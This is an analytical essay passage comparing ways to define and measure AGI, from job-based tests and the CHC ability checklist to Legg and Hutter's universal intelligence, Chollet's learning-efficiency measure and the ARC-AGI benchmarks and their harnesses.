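An eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model can do an ordinary day's work in any job. METR compares models with capable newcomers who know little about the project, while an experienced employee knows the code and the colleagues. Most jobs also lack tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that took people longer, so a time horizon doesn't fit this work. Current models could finish some long coding projects in minutes but couldn't transcribe music that a skilled person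 would write down quickly.

### Jobs, growth and preparing early

People who define AGI by work usually want to draw conclusions about the economy. If software could do most jobs at least as well as people and at lower cost, employers would have a strong reason to use it, and wages in those jobs could fall. Companies could also get more work done by renting more computers, so output would depend less on how many people were available, and growth could be much faster.

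The dental practice shows why the second conclusion needs care. Even if Clerk were free, it would save at most 24 percent of the wages, and the practice could treat few extra patients unless Clerk also saved the dentists' time. The work that machines can't do limits the gains from automating the rest. Jack Clark, in Import AI (2026), compares the spread of AI's abilities with the spread of the areas where people keep a comparative advantage, meaning the work that it still makes sense to give them.

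One reason to prepare now is the speed of change. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than eightfold in a year, while retraining programs and tax changes often take several years. By the time machines outperformed people at *most* work, many workers would already have lost their jobs or taken pay cuts, so it would make little sense to wait until then.

Governments get less warning if AI progress comes in jumps. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. It found broad, continuous improvement and little evidence of sudden leaps in narrow groups of tasks. That is encouraging for planners, but gradual improvement can still have sudden effects. Raising an agent's reliability from 80 to 95 percent on each of six independent steps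 increases its chance of finishing the whole task from 26 to 74 percent, which might be enough for an employer to start using it.

### Is useful work a sign of general ability?

A narrow product can earn billions, as the software that chooses which advertisements to show beside search results does. This is a serious objection to tests based on money alone, such as the $100 billion profit target that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once attached to AGI in their contract. It is a weaker objection to the Charter's definition, because no single product does most of the work in an economy. A large collection of narrow products might, though, so a definition meant to pick out a general system also needs Nilsson's requirement that one system learn the jobs.

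Another objection is that adoption lags behind ability. Hospitals may wait for regulators, and firms may be tied to old software, so counting the jobs that machines actually do would underestimate what they can do. The lag varies a lot. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that generative AI reached close to 53 percent of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, but trying a chatbot is much easier than replacing a worker with one. Adoption can also run ahead of ability, as when a company replaces its support staff with a worse but cheaper bot. The Charter avoids both problems if "outperform" refers to what a system can do, whether or not anyone deploys it.

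A harder problem is that a machine may need a different workplace. A dishwasher can't wash dishes at a sink with a sponge, but it works well in a kitchen with the right plumbing. Similarly, an AI agent might fail as a drop-in remote worker but do very well once a company has rewritten its procedures and organized its records. The drop-in test would underestimate that agent. But if we allow any amount of redesign, even a vending machine outperforms a shopkeeper. A reasonable compromise is to allow changes that an employer would find worth paying for, include their cost in the comparison, and report the result with and without the changes.

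Defenders of work-based definitions can accept much of this and reply that most people care mainly about the work. A bookkeeper who loses a job to Clerk has little reason to care whether Clerk understands bookkeeping or would score well on an intelligence test, and the same is true of a client who gets accurate accounts at a tenth of the price. That reply holds for jobs and prices, but people often want the word AGI to cover more. A list of the jobs a system does today gives only indirect evidence about how it would handle a job that doesn't exist yet.

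## Can AGI be defined by matching human mental abilities?

Employers hire people with no experience of a job partly because they expect general abilities such as memory and reasoning to carry over. Some researchers therefore define AGI by those abilities instead of by jobs. The most detailed attempt is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025 with 32 co-authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Kevin McGrew. It defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. The definition leaves out physical skills and the specialist know-how of particular jobs.

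This is still a performance threshold, but the tasks come from the tests psychologists use to measure human intelligence.

### How psychologists divide up intelligence

Suppose 1,000 people take six tests: vocabulary, history, science, mazes, jigsaws and rotating objects in the head. People who do well at vocabulary usually do well at history, and people who are good at mazes are usually good at jigsaws. Vocabulary and maze scores also tend to rise together, but less closely. Factor analysis is a statistical method for identifying a few underlying dimensions that could produce such a pattern. Here it would probably yield one for knowledge and one for visual thinking. Because all six scores tend to rise together, it could also yield a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation across the tests.

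The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, combines the results of about a century of such studies. It arranges abilities in three levels, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a complicated picture, at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. *A Definition of AGI* calls it the best-supported model of human intelligence, but also cites psychologists who have challenged the theory.

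### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks's team adapted the broad abilities into a list of ten, each worth up to 10 points, and a total score of 100 percent means AGI. The team scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the causes of the Thirty Years' War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
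| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Answer questions about a story read two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
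| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Do simple sums quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The paper's summary gives GPT-5 a total of 58 because it lists 5 points for working memory, while the detailed table lists 4. The team's project page gives the total as 57.

The scores come from a list of tasks with pass marks, which anyone can check by hand, rather than from one automatic benchmark. A model gets full marks for science if it earns the top grade on college-level exams for American high-school students in two of physics, chemistry and biology. To get full marks for avoiding invented facts, it must give false answers to fewer than 5 percent of obscure questions without searching the internet. The memory-storage tests take place in a new session with tools switched off, usually after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The model might have to recall a phone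 number, the plot of a 3,000-word story or a user's preference for the Oxford comma.

These pass marks don't quite match the informal definition. Full marks for finding patterns require a score in the top tenth of people, which most well-educated adults would miss by a wide margin if their scores resemble the general population's. Another task is to generate a short, realistic video, which nobody can do without tools. *A Definition of AGI* concedes that a score of 100 percent describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, not somebody who merely has a degree, so a typical graduate would fall short of AGI.

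The scores are also old. In August 2026 the project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Between November 2025 and June 2026, at least six newer models set records on a different index of AI capabilities, kept by the research organization Epoch AI. The 57 percent scored by GPT-5, a 2025 model, could therefore be well below what the systems of late 2026 would score.

The scores can be used to forecast AGI by estimating how hard each missing point would be to gain. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, and Hiscott did this for GPT-5's weaknesses in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). On a set of spatial puzzles, GPT-5 scored 70.8 percent, against 43.8 percent for a model from May 2024 and 88.9 percent for the average person. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close gaps like that one. They were less sure about intuitive physics but thought ordinary engineering might be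 enough there too. The best models did only slightly better than chance at telling whether a video was physically plausible. Only memory storage seemed to need a breakthrough, which they thought would be comparable in size to the first reasoning models of 2024.

Khoja estimated a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. Because Khoja named a test and a pass mark, others can check whether he was right.

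### One score or ten?

GPT-5's total of 57 percent suggests that it is more than halfway to AGI, but combining the same ten scores in other ways can give an overall score of zero. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Taking the lowest score also gives zero. The last row below shows how the results would change if GPT-5 gained just three points for memory storage.

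| Model | Average (percent) | Geometric mean (percent) | Lowest ability (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with 3 points for memory storage | 60 | 54 | 30 |

Those three points raise the average only slightly, but they raise the geometric mean from zero to more than half its maximum. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, while a low score reduces it much less, so it isn't obviously a better measure of balance than the average.

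*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, by Fares Fourati, proposes a compromise. It uses a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The s values are the ten scores, and p sets how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls toward minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for p between −1 and 1, which gives 7 percent for GPT-4 and 24 percent for GPT-5.

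A zero score would make GPT-5's geometric mean 0, so Fourati replaces it with a millionth of full marks and gets 16 percent. Replacing it with 1 percent of full marks would give about 39. We can learn little about GPT-5 from a figure that depends so heavily on an arbitrary constant. Fourati also argues that 24 percent is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on hard reasoning tests, but percentages on unrelated tests have no common scale, so the match is weak evidence.

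Hendrycks's team accepts the main complaint. *A Definition of AGI* warns that a system could score 90 percent overall and still have a disabling form of amnesia, and it recommends publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Khoja's cut-off of 95 percent largely avoids the problem, because a system that reaches it has lost at most five points and must therefore have at least half of the ten points available for each ability.

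Giving each ability equal weight is another choice that affects the total. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are all learned largely at school, and GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 points for them. Counting the three as one ability would lower its total from 57 to 47 percent. Merging memory storage with memory retrieval instead would raise the total to 61 percent. It would also remove the only zero, so the geometric mean would rise from zero to 54 percent without any change in what GPT-5 can do. Splitting the abilities more finely would add zeros, because GPT-5 scored zero on several narrower skills, including keeping a beat.

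*A Definition of AGI* defends equal weights as a way of staying neutral. In people, reasoning tests predict performance on many other tests, which might justify giving reasoning extra weight. The paper allows that other weights could be reasonable, but it doesn't assume that this pattern holds for machines. That is a fair reason not to favor reasoning, but it doesn't make the total neutral, because somebody still had to decide what counts as one ability.

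### Should a successful workaround count?

A model can use a strength to compensate for a weakness, which *A Definition of AGI* calls a "capability contortion". The paper's main example concerns the context window, the amount of text and other material a model can take in at once. If a programmer loads a whole project into the window, the model can answer questions about it as though it remembered the project. But it has stored nothing, so it needs the same material again in the next session. Similarly, a model that often invents facts can look up the correct ones on the internet, which hides how unreliable its own recall is.

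Hendrycks's team objects on practical grounds to using the context window as a memory. It takes a lot of computation, the model can lose track of what matters in so much material, and it doesn't work for jobs that build on weeks of experience. *Continual Learning*, a 2025 blog post, adds that information disappears once the window overflows, so a home robot, for example, can't remember which plants it watered last week. Hendrycks's team suggests that a real long-term memory might be a part added to the model that keeps adjusting its weights as it learns.

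Suppose the makers of Clerk, the imaginary office assistant, give it a notebook. Every evening it writes down what it learned, and every morning it reads all its notes. If someone teaches it the firm's odd filing system on Monday, it files everything correctly on Tuesday. The firm would reasonably say that Clerk remembers the system. A person who relied on a diary this way would still be a competent employee.

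If Clerk writes 5,000 words of notes a day and its window holds 500,000, its notes will fill the window after 100 working days. From then on, Clerk has to search its notes instead of reading them all, and it may miss a relevant note because nothing prompts it to look. Some things are also hard to write down, such as how to tell from the tone of an email that a client is about to leave.

So whether the notebook counts should depend on how well it works over the periods and tasks that matter. If AGI is defined by performance, and Clerk could use the notebook to learn a job over a year as well as a person does, it would be odd to insist that Clerk had no long-term memory. If the notebook works for a week but fails after six months, a one-week test will mislead. The case against contortions is strongest as a warning about such tests, and much weaker as a claim that only one mechanism can be real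 memory. Someone who defines AGI as a particular kind of mind could still reject the notebook, however well it worked.

Testing a model with its tools switched off, as Hendrycks's team does, shows which abilities belong to the model itself. This helps engineers decide what to fix. But customers use the model with its notebook and search engine, and care how well the whole product works.

### Google DeepMind's profile

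In a framework published at Google DeepMind in March 2026, Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judging what it achieves instead of how it does so. For memory, they would test how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, rather like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

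Their list also has ten entries, but it differs from the CHC list. Eight are basic faculties:

- perception, which extracts information from the senses
- generation, which produces text, speech and actions
- attention, which focuses on what matters
- learning, which acquires new knowledge and skills
- memory, which keeps them over time
- reasoning, which draws valid conclusions
- metacognition, which monitors the system's own thinking
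- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habitual response

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that use several basic faculties. Social cognition covers understanding what other people believe and cooperating with them. It also includes persuasion and deception, which the paper notes could be harmful. The paper recommends measuring speed throughout, but doesn't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware.

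Evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions its developers have never seen, and an independent group checks the results. The evaluators then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they calculate the share of those people the system beats on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles. These are not combined into a total, so evaluators do not have to weight the faculties against each other, but they still have to decide how to combine the tasks within each one.

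Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier tests, including the one by Hendrycks's team, for lacking solid comparisons with people and not covering all of human cognition. Their own paper has a more basic gap, because it profiles only three hypothetical systems. Good tests were especially scarce for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They announced a $200,000 competition to design tests for those five abilities, with entries due by April 16, 2026, and results on June 1. The entries could supply the missing tests, but profiling a real system would also require giving the tests to a sample of people for comparison.

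### Do human abilities fit machines?

Factor analysis finds the ways in which people differ. If everybody got full marks on a test, the scores wouldn't vary, so factor analysis couldn't detect the ability being tested, even if that ability was essential. Machines may lack abilities that people hardly differ in, and may combine abilities in ways no person does.

GPT-4 got full marks for writing essays and none for recognizing letters and decoding words, a pattern we would not expect in a person. It reads text in chunks that often contain several letters, so it can write well without seeing how its words are spelled.

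One weakness can also lower several scores. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when given written descriptions of the puzzles instead of pictures. An engineer also found that enlarging the puzzles in ARC-AGI, another reasoning test, made models do much worse, even though the logic stayed the same. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models probably have more trouble seeing the puzzles than reasoning about them. If so, GPT-5 loses points for poor vision under visual processing, and again under reasoning, working memory and speed.

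A defender can reply that if AGI means doing what people can do, the right checklist is a list of what people can do, even if it doesn't describe how a machine works. Burnell and colleagues take roughly this position. They call their list a starting point, and they expect that some human faculties won't matter for machines and that machines will have others people lack. They draw on brain imaging and studies of patients as well as test scores. This helps because factor analysis only detects differences between people, but all of the evidence still comes from humans.

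I think this reply works for the definition but not for the tests, because no test can include every task. An intelligence test can be short because people's abilities tend to be correlated, so we can partly predict from a few puzzles how a person will handle many others. A machine may solve the puzzles on the test and fail at similar ones, particularly if its developers trained it on that kind of puzzle. Some studies find that AI systems' scores on different tests rise together, but that doesn't show that the ten human categories are the right ones. Evaluators should therefore give a machine more tasks, and more varied ones, than they would give a person. *A Definition of AGI* recommends rewording questions and treats a high benchmark score as necessary but usually not sufficient.

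A test based on human abilities also misses other strengths that matter. Each ability is worth at most 10 points, so a model that proves new theorems scores no higher in mathematics than one that is very good at competition problems. The list gives no credit for abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. It also leaves out bodily skills, and many of its questions assume an English-speaking, mostly American education, which *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges.

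The paper treats AGI as one of several milestones, which need not arrive in a fixed order. It also defines "Pandemic AI", which could design and produce a dangerous new pathogen, "Cyberwarfare AI", which could attack power grids and other infrastructure, and "Recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI research without human help. A system might reach one of the first two with an AGI score far below 100 percent, since designing a pathogen doesn't require musical ability. Governments that want to prevent such attacks therefore need to test for those abilities directly, whatever a system's AGI score.

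## Is general intelligence the ability to learn new skills efficiently?

A checklist of abilities records what a system can do when tested, but not how much practice it needed. Two people could get the same mark in a Hungarian exam, one after six months of evening classes and the other after 20 years in Budapest. Some researchers base their definitions of intelligence on this difference in practice. Like Voss in 2002, they see intelligence as the ability to gain skills, and the skills a system already has as only indirect evidence of it.

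### Success in every possible environment

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave an early mathematical version in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one example, somebody keeps tossing two coins, and the agent earns a dollar whenever it correctly guesses the number of heads. It should always guess one head if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. An agent that learns faster therefore earns more.

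The formal definition covers every environment that a computer program can describe:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Here π is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of environments, and μ is one of them. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, where total reward is capped at 1 in every environment. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits (ones and zeros) of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

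Deep Blue would get a very low score, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still play well if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would need help from its engineers.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because finding K would require running every shorter program to check that none describes the same environment. Some programs run forever, and there is no general method for identifying which ones. Legg and Hutter therefore offer the formula as a definition, and suggest estimating an agent's score by testing the agent in a random sample of environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness worked on a practical version, but warned that the measure is "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can get closer and closer to the true value without anyone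 knowing how close it is.

The weights also depend on the reference machine, in effect the programming language used to describe the environments. Suppose a maze takes 10 bits in one language and a card game takes 20. In a second language, which has card-dealing built in, the card game takes 10 bits and the maze takes 20. If these were the only two environments, an agent that was good at mazes and bad at cards would score higher than one with the opposite strengths in the first language, and lower in the second. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, which limits the effect, but a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but admit that they have no elegant solution to the problem.

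They give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weighting. The weighting has a large effect on scores. A program that described an ordinary office, with its customers and regulations, would be very long, so being good at office work would add almost nothing to an agent's score.

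Under the formula, learning also affects an agent's score only through the total reward. An agent whose designers had built in the right guess for the biased coins would get at least as much reward as one that learned it.

### Skill gained per unit of practice

The AI researcher François Chollet tried to separate those two agents in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that high skill at a known task proves little, because developers can "buy" it with unlimited training data or program the answers in. He defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a chosen range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes:

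(skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system already knows about the task, and experience is the useful new information it receives during training. Generalization difficulty is how much a good solution to the final test differs from what the system could get from its training and starting knowledge. Chollet expresses all three as fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. The full formula averages over the ways training could go and over all the tasks, with more weight on the tasks people value.

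Suppose Clerk, the imaginary office assistant, and a second program, Scribe, both learn a firm's odd filing system. Clerk needs 20 examples and Scribe needs 290, but afterward each files 90 percent of a new batch of documents correctly. A third program, Rulebook, also gets 90 percent, but only because its programmers wrote the firm's rules into it.

| System | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
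|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Scribe | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| Rulebook | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary test would rank all three equally. On Chollet's measure, Clerk scores ten times as high as Scribe, and Rulebook scores zero because it had nothing to work out. Scribe's experience can exceed 1 because a slow learner has to receive the same information several times. Scribe's score in the table is probably too high, since 290 examples would leave fewer surprises in the test, which would reduce the generalization difficulty.

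Chollet argues that generality is a matter of degree within a chosen range of tasks, not something a system simply has or lacks. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he doesn't want a single scale for all possible minds. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at many sports, but the human body would be useless on Venus or in the open ocean. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but bad at finding the longest one, and they can hardly solve puzzles in four dimensions.

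His formula also relies on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. He offers it as a guide to designing tests, not as the one true definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, one speaker doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is the same as efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Legg and Hutter similarly ask whether a child, who learns quickly, is less intelligent than an adult, who makes fewer mistakes. A patient choosing a surgeon would want one who is already good at the operation, however long the training took, but learning speed matters more when the job is new to everyone.

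### Adapting without enough knowledge or time

In 1995, Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources". This adds the condition that the system must act before it knows enough to be certain, and without the time or computing power to consider every option.

This condition excludes AIXI, the agent with the maximum possible universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's theory. AIXI considers every possible future in every environment it might be in, and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Since AIXI never runs short of computing power, it does not adapt in Wang's sense.

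Legg and Hutter reject Wang's condition. They argue that if limited resources are unavoidable, there is no need to mention them, and that if somebody invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagine a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person. We wouldn't call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

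The rat is a good argument against dividing a score by brain size, but Wang's definition is about the kind of problem a system can handle and doesn't require that division. Finding an answer by checking a billion possibilities is a different achievement from guessing it after seeing three examples. This difference now matters in practice because developers can often raise a model's score by paying for more computing.

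### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published his definition along with a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. The rule in one task is to move a red object toward a blue one until they touch, and in another it is to complete a symmetrical pattern.

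The tasks need only the sort of knowledge young children have, such as that objects persist, small groups can be counted, and shapes have an inside and an outside. Each task has its own rule, so practice on one should help little with the next. Chollet couldn't calculate priors and experience, so he aimed to keep them low and roughly equal for everyone.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two people tried the private test tasks of ARC-AGI-1, scored 97 and 98 percent, and solved every task between them. For ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025, between two and ten people tried each task, and the designers kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. When the designers describe the tasks as 100 percent solvable by humans, they mean that some people solved each one, so a typical person could still fail many of them.

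GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o reached only 5 percent in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent at a cost of about $26 a task. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5 percent at about $4,560 a task, while a person would do a task for about $5. These figures come from *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but said o3 was not AGI, partly because it still failed some very easy tasks.

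Models now score close to the maximum on both of these tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. But developers have found ways to give their models relevant practice. OpenAI used 75 percent of the public training tasks to train the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested. Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's number code for colors in its reasoning, although nobody had mentioned the code or the name of the test. Chollet and colleagues infer that Gemini 3's training included a lot of ARC data, but can't tell how much this helped.

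### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level that a model completes:

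level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

If people need 10 actions to finish a level and the model needs 100, the model scores 1 percent for that level. Later levels count for more, and a model that uses fewer actions than people do can earn only a small bonus. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. The score therefore penalizes blind trial and error and measures how much experience of the game the model needed.

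*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the games, reports that 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished. Half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. The four leading models that the paper lists scored between 0.1 and 0.5 percent at launch.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a stronger contrast, with humans scoring 100 percent and AI 0.26 percent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that these figures use different scales. The human figure means people can finish every game, while the AI figure also measures efficiency. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public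 games.

Models passed that level within six months. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra's results followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives them for two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort. Costs here are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
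|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. Because it excludes people who got stuck, it is a higher standard than the median tester's performance.

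Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

Other companies soon caught up. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. Smaller models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 89 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.82 percent on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in this year's competition for offline, open-source systems scored 72.56 percent on the games.

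### What the harness changes

Since the model and the games were the same, the gap between Astra's two sets of scores comes from the harness. The main difference here is memory, although a harness can also determine whether the model sees the game as pictures or as lists of objects, as *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains.

The standard harness keeps the notes a model writes but discards its private reasoning after every move. OpenAI noticed in July that this forced GPT-5.6 Sol to work out the game again each time, and that the harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The Provider Adapter gives Astra the same two features.

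The standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, and a model's score depends partly on how well it writes notes to itself. The Provider Adapter tests a model with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both results, though it originally planned to exclude harnesses from its official results. It still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

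The Provider Adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. They would have done much worse if they had forgotten their reasoning after every move. The standard score is still informative, because it suggests that Astra's notes often omit information it needs. That could matter in a long job, where even a good summary eventually loses details.

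Other harnesses help much more directly. ARC Prize built one with as much human knowledge of the games as possible, and its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists that harness at 95.3 percent on the public games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at zero on another. In such cases, much of the intelligence comes from the people who wrote the harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet's rule allows general settings that any customer can use and rejects harnesses made for the test.

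Some harnesses are harder to classify. *Schema* (2026) describes one that raised scores on the public games from 1.2–20.2 percent to 86.1–99.2 percent without changing the underlying models. The paper concludes that leading models can already understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use their knowledge. If so, the launch scores of under 1 percent greatly underestimated what models could learn, although the public games are easier than the private ones.

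### Efficient in what?

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On these games, Astra is as efficient as a human when efficiency is measured in actions, but far less efficient when it is measured in money. Its 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games in the test set, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game, before bonuses. Chollet recognized in his 2019 paper that computing, time, energy and risk might also matter. An employer would care most about money, but a robot exploring a collapsed building needs to avoid wrong moves even if the computing is expensive.

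Counting actions also covers only part of Chollet's formula. It measures experience within the game but not the priors Astra brought to it, which came from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Chollet can reply that most of this knowledge is irrelevant to the games and so hardly counts. But practice on similar games would count. The ARC-AGI-3 paper warns that developers could train a model on large numbers of them, and the foundation made the private games different from the public ones partly to prevent this from working.

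Outsiders can't easily check how much practice of this kind a model has had. Astra's results are therefore strong evidence that it can learn a new game in very few moves, but weaker evidence that it needs as little preparation as a person. The comparison is also imprecise because some of the human testers had presumably played video games for years.

### Has ARC Prize moved the goalposts?

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change in what AI can do but doesn't call it AGI, though people at OpenAI have. It explains that the games in its test are narrow, with fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is complex and open-ended. It also notes having said at launch that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. Chollet said the same about the first ARC test in 2024, when o3 did well on it.

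This position is consistent with the foundation's definition, which covers "any skill a human can" acquire. That includes surgery and plumbing, which take years to learn, while people usually finish or give up on one of these games within half an hour. Each game is also separate, so a player never has to build on what it learned in an earlier one. A system could get a perfect score on the games and still be unable to learn most human jobs.

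Rule changes since launch have also helped AI systems. The Decoder reported in March that the human baseline was the second-best of ten players, but it is now the median of those who complete a level. ARC Prize also began reporting results with the memory features that OpenAI had requested. An organization determined to deny that AGI had arrived would probably not have made either change.

Critics still have some grounds for complaint, because if the response to every success is a harder test, no result will ever count as AGI. In 2019 Chollet suggested that a machine with human-level results on his puzzles could learn a range of tasks close to that of human thought, though he called this highly speculative. In 2026 Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented ARC-AGI-3 as such a warning. Readers who took that headline seriously could reasonably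 expect a verdict once a model passed.

In his post on o3, Chollet says that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This gives the series an end point, but no test can show that such tasks don't exist, so ARC Prize can keep looking indefinitely. To justify not calling Astra AGI, it should eventually produce a task that ordinary people learn easily and Astra does not.

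ARC Prize is exploring how a successor could test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve itself further. These abilities are important to measure, but few people could design a better AI or make an original discovery. A model that failed such a test might still learn as well as an ordinary person. Denying that it was AGI because of that failure would move the goalposts by changing the comparison group from the general public to the best researchers.

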